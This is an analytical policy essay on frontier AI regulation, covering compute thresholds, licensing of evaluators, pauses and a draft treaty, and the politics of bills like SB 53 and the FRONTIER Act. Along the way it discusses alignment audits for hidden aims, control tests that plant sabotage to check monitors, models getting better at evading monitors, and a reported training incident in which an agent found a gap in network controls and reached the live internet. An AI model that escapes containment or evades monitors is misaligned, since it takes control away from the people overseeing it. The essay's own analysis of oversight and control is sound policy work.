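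No comparable test exists for alignment. Khan observes that loss of control has no accepted measure, although it is one of the central risks in OpenAI's blueprint. Suppose a licensing office requires a less than 1% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. If the chance was 10% before the audit, the audit would need to catch about 91% of such aims for a clean result to meet that standard. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment caught 58% of planted behaviours, so the office would have to refuse every application. If it instead accepted a statement that auditors had looked and found nothing, almost every developer would get a licence, including one whose model had a dangerous hidden aim.

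The FRONTIER Act has a version of this problem in its rules for evaluators. Before licensing an evaluator, the Under Secretary must find that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the required level of safety. No honest applicant could promise that for loss of control. Companies have to hire an evaluator only once the Under Secretary has licensed one. The Under Secretary could therefore apply the standard strictly and leave even the largest companies without an assessment, or apply it leniently and license evaluators whose methods miss a great deal.

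This is a strong argument against making proof of alignment a condition of a licence, but a weaker one against other licences that misalignment might justify. A licensing office could assume that the model may be untrustworthy and test whether the company would catch it misbehaving. Testers could plant sabotage in the company's code, or instruct a model to attempt some, and count how often the monitors noticed. The result, such as 95 attempts caught out of 100, would measure the company's defences but not the model's aims. The office could require the company to pass this test before using the model internally, when the requirement would do the most good.

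Such a licence should cover only the models the company tested and any weaker ones. AISI found that recent models are better at evading monitors, so defences that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. A model might also try tricks that no tester thought of.

A power to block can be used on good evidence that a model is misaligned, so nobody has to prove that a model is aligned. It would suit cases where auditors caught a model sabotaging its overseers, but it offers no protection against a model that hides its sabotage well. Anyone who thinks concealment is the main danger will find this power inadequate, even if it covers internal use.

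### Who pays, and who writes the rules

Getting permission takes time as well as money. A 30-day wait is a nuisance for a company with billions in revenue, but a start-up with a year's cash would use up about a twelfth of it. Khan compares pre-release audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up enters the frontier.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this by exempting smaller companies from the expensive duties. The hypothetical start-up with no revenue and a model at 2 × 10^26 operations would owe only transparency and incident reports. But the exemption goes too far, because a company enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on AI and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's proposed size test fits the danger better, because a company meets it with either large revenue or large research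 spending.

Established companies may also shape the rules in their own favour. Large companies have previewed the unpublished federal review framework, while the White House largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide which companies the rules cover or how it reaches a decision.

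Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan thinks some help from industry is unavoidable because most of the expertise is there. But she also thinks that whoever defines a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She recommends that CAISI keep the final say over the content of its methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them.

### Political abuse and neglect

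A government that can stop a company's main product could also use that power to punish the company. The Fable 5 order led to much speculation about the administration's motives, which was hard to settle without a published standard or a hearing. Anthropic suggests that an agency should have to go to court before imposing a remedy, and should treat equally capable models alike. The second rule would have required the government to explain why it blocked Fable 5 but not the weaker models that could find the same flaws.

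The FRONTIER Act gives the emergency power to one politician, the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, but doesn't need their agreement. A hearing officer whom the Secretary chooses may also conduct the hearing on a provisional order. Earlier access to a court would be a simple improvement.

Officials may also do too little. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the current Commerce Secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would run the system. Writing about the June draft, Bullock argued that a legal structure is worth having even under an uninterested government, because a later government could use it quickly after a serious scare. That is persuasive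 as long as the weak federal law doesn't replace stronger state laws in the meantime.

### Evaluators who compete to be lenient

If evaluators are licensed, an official doesn't have to decide on every model, but companies may hire whichever evaluator demands the least. Bullock expects this to happen under the Illinois law, where the developer chooses and pays its auditor. He thinks only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves everything.

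The FRONTIER Act also has the developer choose the evaluator, but it removes most of that threat, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. The main deterrent is losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the evaluator verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This exception gives evaluators a good reason to put unwelcome findings in writing.

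In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues for a competitive market of evaluators who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition might well produce better methods. But catastrophes are rare, so outcomes are weak evidence of which evaluators are careless. An evaluator whose approved models together carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. The Under Secretary would have to judge evaluators mainly by their work, for instance by giving them models with planted problems and counting how many they found.

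Anthropic proposes that a government agency rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random. A shared industry fund could pay the evaluators. Both changes would help more than disclosure rules, because developers would no longer choose their own evaluators or pay them directly.

Khan asks why private evaluators should do the work at all, when there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government staff would not depend on the companies for fees, and they could use classified knowledge about weapons. But they would have to be recruited largely from the same laboratories, at lower pay, and many would expect to return. She therefore wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before evaluators can go back to the industry. Anthropic also thinks a government agency should ideally be able to do this work, and might eventually replace private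 evaluators.

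## Should crossing a threshold ever mean stopping?

A compute cap uses the threshold as a limit rather than a first filter. It bars everyone from training a model with more than a set number of operations, however good their security or test results, whereas a licence lets a developer continue once it has satisfied an official or an evaluator.

Errors in the number therefore matter more when crossing the threshold is illegal. If a government sets the threshold ten times too low, a reporting rule only makes the developers of some harmless models write unnecessary reports, while under a ban they can't legally build those models at all. If the government sets a cap ten times too high, a company can legally build the kind of system the cap was supposed to prevent.

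Anyone who agrees with Heim and Koessler that crude measures should trigger only light duties will object to using compute this way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reply to this objection in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a compute cap at least applies before the dangerous model exists.

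The same difficulty makes it hard to choose a cap. Scher and colleagues propose 10^24 operations. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* works through an example with a cap of 10^27, a thousand times higher. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as many operations as the lower cap would allow, but less than 4% of the higher one.

Stops also differ in how they begin and end. A permanent cap has no planned end. A conditional pause ends when somebody meets a requirement, such as solving a safety problem or setting up a regulator. A bad test result or an accident can also trigger a pause, so a pause doesn't always need a compute threshold.

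### The open letter and the draft treaty

The best-known call for a pause is a 2023 open letter, quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. The laboratories carried on. The letter gave no compute figure, and the passage asking for the pause set a minimum length but no safety standard for ending it.

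Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is far more precise. The United States and China would lead it, and its limits would apply to all members.

| Training compute | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Legal with advance approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Legal without approval |
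| More than 10^23 of further training on a model older than the treaty | Illegal |

Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to disclose its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list. If monitoring then revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the treaty's technical body could order a pause.

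Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by keeping track of chips. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At 40% of top speed, 10^24 operations would take five years. Anyone trying to break the cap in secret would therefore have to hide many more chips or link many small groups of them.

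In declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also require slow network connections between chips to hinder training, which needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

The treaty would also restrict research, because a cap alone would gradually stop working as algorithms improved. It would prohibit or control work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on better AI chips and on training methods that could evade the limits. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. If sanctions failed to stop a country from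 pursuing superintelligence, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a global moratorium. It started from the same limit of 10^24 operations, but two years of better algorithms now allow a considerably more capable model within that limit.

The 2025 draft also relies on an assumption that is out of date. It lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. If models can now do much of the work of inventing better ones, that work would continue in data centres even if large training runs were banned. Inspectors would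 have to check what people use the models for, which Scher and colleagues recognise would be more invasive.

### Twenty years, or until there is a regulator

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for an international response that would deal with the risk of extinction for at least 20 years. That would allow time for a great deal of safety research, but reaching the end of the period would not show that the research had succeeded. The plan would also have developers or cloud providers shut down a model in an emergency. One reader objected that a company might hesitate because of the cost, and suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown instead.

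On September 3, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a planned bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the law could be dissolved, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

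The summary bans systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so, as well as systems able to disempower humanity. It doesn't give a compute threshold. The bar is surprisingly low, since superintelligence usually means something well beyond human ability. Anthropic reports that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing what to work on. A court could rule either way on such a model. With a compute cap, a developer at least knows beforehand whether a training run is legal.

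Congress seems unlikely to pass the ban soon. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that on September 10 Sanders was still preparing to introduce it, and that people involved thought only a rival bill from Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had a chance before 2027.

### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI halted some of its work at least three times in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks because staff had seen new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. Staff used what they learned to write new tests.

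According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tightened security and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and did smaller runs to gather more evidence that the models were aligned.

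The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it covered. When it raised a highest-priority alert, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work.

The next pause followed an escape on September 20. OpenAI had given an agent a stored copy of the web to search during training, but the agent found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had assumed in its safety argument that such access was impossible. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI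 disclosed that its agents had also acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

No compute threshold triggered any of these pauses. OpenAI stopped because of how its models had behaved and what one of them might be able to do. Size did affect which runs stayed on hold in August, when the company delayed its largest run and allowed smaller ones. A cap of 10^27 might not have affected these models, and a cap of 10^24 would have stopped them long before anybody saw a problem.

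The September pause had clear conditions for ending. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap, then test the system further by attacking it. Eleven days of such work can show that one escape route is closed, but it provides little evidence of whether a model would use another. The August post came closer to addressing misalignment by calling for "more evidence of alignment", but it did not specify what evidence would let the largest run go ahead.

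OpenAI has since argued for making this sort of check routine. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that by December the company wanted shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or what would count as passing.

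### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic made its offer in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. It was concerned that AI systems might become able to design and train their own successors without people, which would make any misalignment harder to notice and correct. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Such an agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic did not propose a compute threshold for any of this.

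The offer required little of Anthropic at the time, because nobody could yet verify such a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes that it came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to look at the company's actions. In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it did not need to do the same, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September it again called for "coordinated pacing", as Fortune (2026) reported, and later in the year it paused its own riskiest reinforcement learning.

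But conditional offers can still be sincere. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also stopped, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If every leading company will pause only when it can see that the others have, they may all carry on even though they would all prefer to stop. Reliable verification could then lead them to pause, even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

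The companies might also need legal permission. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has examined whether rival laboratories can legally agree to pause. Governments could remove that problem by ordering the pause themselves, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

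### If nobody can verify alignment

The main argument for stopping is that alignment audits are weak. Once a model has a dangerous ability, capability tests can no longer show that it is safe, so its developer has to rely on the model's good tendencies or on containment. If auditors can't verify those tendencies and the model may be able to defeat the containment, more testing won't make it safe to continue, and the developer should stop before training such a model.

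Scher and colleagues add that the harm could be permanent, because nobody could correct a superintelligent system that had taken control. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show when to stop. METR was unsure that Anthropic could have caught hidden aims in Opus 4.6 but still judged the risk very low, partly because security and monitoring limited what the model could do. Unverified alignment is therefore tolerable as long as containment works. The main disagreement is about how long it will work, and recent events at OpenAI give the pessimists some support. OpenAI's models got past controls in July, the company spent weeks strengthening those controls, and in September another agent found a gap.

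Scher and colleagues want to stop well before containment fails, because nobody can predict when it will. Waiting also makes a stop harder to enforce, since there will be more chips to find and existing models will be more dangerous to leave running.

Someone who worries mainly about misuse has less reason to support stopping. Safeguards on the model and public defences such as vaccine stockpiles reduce the harm even if nobody understands the model's aims. Most of that harm, though terrible, would also leave people able to learn from it. On this view, a developer should delay releasing a dangerous ability but can usually continue training.

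### Misuse as a reason to stop

The misuse argument for a pause is stronger where defence is slow or impossible. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, and that defenders are now held back by repairing flaws rather than finding them. If programmers could repair, hypothetically, 2,000 a month, they would need more than five months. A pause would give them that time before attackers had an equally good tool.

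Restricting who can use the finished model would also provide more time, with less disruption than a pause, as long as nobody steals the weights and no rival releases a similar model. A pause that covered rivals would protect against such a release and prevent the publication of new, more capable weights.

Biological weapons may be harder to defend against than hacking. Scher and colleagues expect some technologies to favour the attacker so heavily that no affordable defence will work. In that case delay is valuable in itself, and even someone who thinks AI systems have no aims could support a long halt. Scher and colleagues explicitly invite such support, and say a halt would also reduce other dangers, including war, mass unemployment and concentration of power.

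A cap would come too late for models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. The treaty is meant to limit further training of these models, but it can't withdraw published weights. It wouldn't affect an attacker who needs only the models' existing capabilities.

### Misalignment as a reason to continue

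People who fear misalignment may oppose a stop because somebody less careful would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If American companies stayed paused for a year, the Chinese company could lead for the second half of it. Anthropic also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers use it to catch up.

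This is a good objection to a long pause by one country or company. It is much weaker against a short pause to repair a known fault, since eleven days is a small part of a six-month lead. It also doesn't apply to a treaty that every serious competitor joins, if members can detect cheating. Anthropic thinks detecting cheating will be much harder than in earlier arms control, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they would have inspectors look for chips instead of runs. Frontier training still takes thousands of chips, but that number will fall if secret research makes training more efficient.

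In Aguirre's example, the US government would ask companies to stop training above 10^27 operations and warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not take similar steps. That protects the United States from falling behind, but American companies could then resume without anything having become safer.

A cap might also make the eventual restart more dangerous. The draft treaty lets factories keep making chips under supervision, so if governments lifted the cap all at once after ten years, a developer might jump from 10^24 operations to a thousand or ten thousand times as many. Auditors would then have no intermediate models to learn from. Raising the limit in small steps would largely avoid this.

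The remaining objection is that researchers need capable models to learn how to align them. OpenAI discovered the failures of its long-running model by using it, after its tests had missed them. Models may also do some of the research. In an Anthropic experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers spent a week closing about 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, for about $18,000 in compute. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

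Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can safely solve alignment for its successors, because a model capable enough to do so may be too capable to trust. But their treaty would still let researchers study today's models and retrain them with up to 10^23 operations, with possible exceptions for safety evaluations. Those models offer plenty of unsolved problems, so the need for research is a weak argument against stopping now. It gets stronger if the most serious forms of misalignment appear only in models that nobody is allowed to build.

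### What would let work resume?

If alignment can't be verified, a pause that lasts until models are proven safe would be permanent, unless researchers find better ways to check. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending a pause that don't require proof. These include several years of success in solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The conditions depend on the judgement of experts, who already disagree widely about how hard alignment is. The treaty has no expiry date, and the United States and China would both have to agree to any change, so either could keep the cap in place.

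The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would be easier to end. The new agency might write its rules and start reviewing models within two years, even if nobody understood alignment any better by then. Their separate ban on superintelligence would still apply after the pause ended, so the pause mainly gives the government time to organise itself.

A cap that rose in stages could make the requirement more concrete. For example, before governments raised it from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24, auditors might have to find 95 of 100 hidden aims that other researchers had planted in models at the existing limit. If the auditors failed, the limit would stay where it was. Misalignment that arose naturally could still be harder to find than the planted kind, but researchers would know what they had to improve.

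Anthropic asked who decides on a pause, and after an accident it has so far been the company itself. OpenAI chose when to stop in September, set the conditions for resuming and judged that it had met them. A law could require the developer to publish such conditions when the pause begins and have an independent evaluator confirm the repairs before training restarts. An independent check would have been practical in September, because an outsider could have tested whether an agent could still reach the internet.

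## Do people who agree on a threshold split over the duties?

Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, both want rules based on training compute. Anthropic would use its threshold to require evaluations, while MIRI's draft treaty would use one to make most large training runs illegal. A natural explanation for such disagreements is that people fear different dangers. Some may accept a compute threshold because large models could help criminals, and others because large models could escape human control. Their views on the duties would then depend on which danger they fear.

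The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, that people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. Two people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, one because the species is useful to humans and the other because it has value of its own. Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Agreement on a compute threshold may be closer to this second case, because a threshold with no duties attached places no burden on anyone.

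In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to a different division in AI policy, between people concerned with AI's immediate harms and people concerned with its long-term ones. They argued that the two groups could support many of the same policies without first agreeing on which problems matter most. This explains how a coalition can form, but not what will break it up.

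### What the hypothesis predicts

If the feared danger decides which duties people want, we should observe several things:

- People who fear the same danger mostly want the same duties.
- Adding a danger to a bill, or removing one, changes who supports it, even if the duties stay equally strict.
- People who fear misuse favour capability tests and safeguards at release, while people who fear misalignment favour alignment audits and duties that cover internal use.
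- When a coalition breaks up, its members argue about which danger the law should address.

Many people fear both dangers, which makes the hypothesis harder to test. But it should still roughly hold for those who clearly worry more about one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Two California bills come close to an experiment, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both with the same compute threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

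| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26, for models costing over $100 million to train | Above 10^26, with heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Misuse | Covered | Covered |
| Harm by a model acting on its own | Covered | Covered |
| Main duties | Safety protocol before training; ability to shut the model down; no release at unreasonable risk; yearly audits | Published safety framework; risk summaries; incident reports |
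| Anthropic's position | Benefits probably outweigh costs, after amendments | Endorsed |

The duties became far lighter, although the dangers stayed much the same. SB 1047 would also have created a state board to issue guidance, set audit standards and update which models the law covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic was worried about both weapons and loss of control in 2024 and in 2025, so a change in its fears can't explain why it responded more warmly to SB 53.

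Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also opposed SB 1047, partly because she expected its burden to hurt universities and small developers. She then helped lead a working group whose report favoured a lighter burden, and SB 53 was written to carry out the group's recommendations.

The committee lists 13 concessions to SB 53's opponents that narrowed the bill, and they support the same conclusion. Legislators dropped the independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers were covered. None of the 13 removed misuse or loss of control from the bill. An exemption for information that is publicly available elsewhere mainly affects misuse, and keeping assessments of internal use confidential mainly affects misalignment. Most of the others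 made the law cheaper to obey or reduced what it covered.

Even then, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless it changed further. (The committee warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.)

This is fairly good evidence against the hypothesis, because the threshold and the dangers barely changed while the support changed a lot. But the comparison is imperfect, because by 2025 Newsom had a report from his own experts to rely on, and Wiener had learned from a year of argument what Newsom would sign.

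Illinois then passed the yearly audit requirement that California had dropped. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the state's House passed SB 315 unanimously, with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. Another group, backed by both the firm and OpenAI, supported the bill once it had passed. Transformer infers from the two developers' endorsements that they did not expect the audits to be onerous. That seems right, since the auditor mostly checks whether a company follows its own framework.

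A tougher bill in Massachusetts would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risk. Anthropic has broken with other large technology companies over the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. An evaluator who judges the risk can reach a conclusion the company dislikes, whichever danger it concerns.

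### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill was based on the company's June framework. It is a harder test of the hypothesis than SB 1047 because most of the people who attacked it take catastrophic risk as seriously as Anthropic does.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) lists the three ways this could happen: the model creating or releasing a biological weapon, the model going beyond human control, or a cyberattack. The draft therefore held misuse and loss of control to the same standard.

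Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out how the rest would work:

- The Commerce Department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the risk met this standard. No other agency or official could suspend one.
- Independent evaluators would register with the department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.
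- An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.
- Federal law would replace some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with an emergency power to stop models. He objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who worries, as he did about the Illinois audits, that auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

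The court procedure attracted the most anger. The judge would decide every question afresh, without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

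Suppose officials think a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $5 trillion, and that taking it offline would cost its users and developer $2 billion. The expected harm of leaving it online is $5 billion, so taking it offline is worthwhile. But the $2 billion is the only one of these amounts that the draft specifically tells the judge to consider. The government would also have trouble describing a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening as imminent.

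The remaining dispute was about preemption, or federal law overriding state law. Like FRONTIER, Anthropic's draft would displace the states' frontier laws, but Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court to restrict a model would probably be harder under the draft than it is today.

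None of these objections depends on which danger one fears. Self-certified evaluators could miss a model helping someone with a virus as easily as they could miss it committing sabotage, and a one-sided balancing test would obstruct the government in either case.

Hashim's assessment of the draft gives an even stronger reason to doubt the hypothesis. Hashim credits the draft with some improvements on FRONTIER, including provisions on containment failures and the risks of automating AI research, which are mainly misalignment concerns. If fear of misalignment decided which bills people supported, these provisions should have won over some of the people who share that fear. But Hashim thinks the improvements are small compared with the draft's two large steps back, on blocking and evaluators.

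### How Anthropic replied

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino answered the critics within days in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down its models. He said the power to block a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

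Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls, which it used against Fable 5. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account, in which no other agency or official could suspend a model. If Cimino is right, the government could still bypass the court procedure whenever it found a foreign-policy reason to do so.

Mowshowitz's answer fits the hypothesis better than the rest of this dispute, because the danger he fears affects the duty he wants. Cimino had compared a blocking order with urgent orders in workplace and chemical safety. Mowshowitz objects that those are ordinary dangers, where one can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible and could include a permanent loss of control. He would therefore let the government take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

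But he makes the same argument about other kinds of very large catastrophe. He also points out that, under the workplace safety law Cimino referred to, a judge can issue a temporary order before the company is notified. Anyone who fears an engineered pandemic could accept all of this.

The disagreement had narrowed by December. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on December 7 that the preemption clause was too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a nearly complete bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text himself and that he said the team had gone beyond its task.

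凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that reproduces part of the post, lists five measures that Amodei promised to support:

- internal risk assessments;
- compulsory tests and audits;
- evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's;
- waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI;
- delaying or blocking models that pose serious safety risks.

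Amodei also said that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, which is much closer to what the critics wanted. He and the critics did not need to agree on whether misuse or misalignment was the greater danger, and he insisted that they had always shared a goal.

### A Senate bill about weapons

The Senate's main effort looks more likely to support the hypothesis, because it sounds like a bill about misuse. Gold reported on September 10 that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said he was working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats".

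Klobuchar described the bill more broadly than Cruz did. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), she spoke of overseeing "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and of making developers test models with government experts. The negotiators had not released the text at that point, so neither Cruz's post nor Klobuchar's statement settles whether the bill covers loss of control.

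Some of the powers under discussion could address either danger. Rozen's sources said the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role in blocking unsafe models and barring states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. People disagreed over the same issues in Anthropic's draft a month later.

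In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with the warning that "people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. His warning, which was not mainly about weapons, gave the talks new urgency. The politicians who responded to it shared a fear but wanted very different duties. Senator Bernie Sanders planned to ban superintelligence and pause development. Representative Ro Khanna wanted the government to certify new models, create a new agency and impose criminal penalties on companies that broke the rules. The three senators were discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions.

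The talks ran into trouble almost at once over how far the bill should go. Gold (2026) reported the dispute in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* after Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's leading Democrat, raised concerns publicly. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that his committee could not vote on it before the November election. Cantwell then published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

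None of these accounts describes a disagreement between senators who fear weapons and senators who fear rogue systems. One could still have happened in private, and the full text of the bill would be better evidence than what senators tell reporters.

### What surveys of experts can tell us

A survey could test the hypothesis more directly, by asking people which danger they fear most and which duties they support.

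The best-known survey of experts' policy preferences is *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. In 2023 they asked 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what those companies should do, and 51 experts replied. On average, the respondents agreed with every statement. About 98% at least somewhat agreed that companies should test for dangerous capabilities before release, restrict how people use their models, and submit to outside audits.

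Schuett and colleagues did not divide respondents by the danger they feared most. But 98% of 51 people is everyone except one, so people who feared misuse and people who feared misalignment can't have disagreed much on those measures, unless almost everyone in the sample feared the same thing.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. The survey asked what companies should do, not what the law should require of them, and a person can favour an audit while opposing a law that requires one. The researchers also chose the experts as leaders in a small field, and the survey is now three years old.

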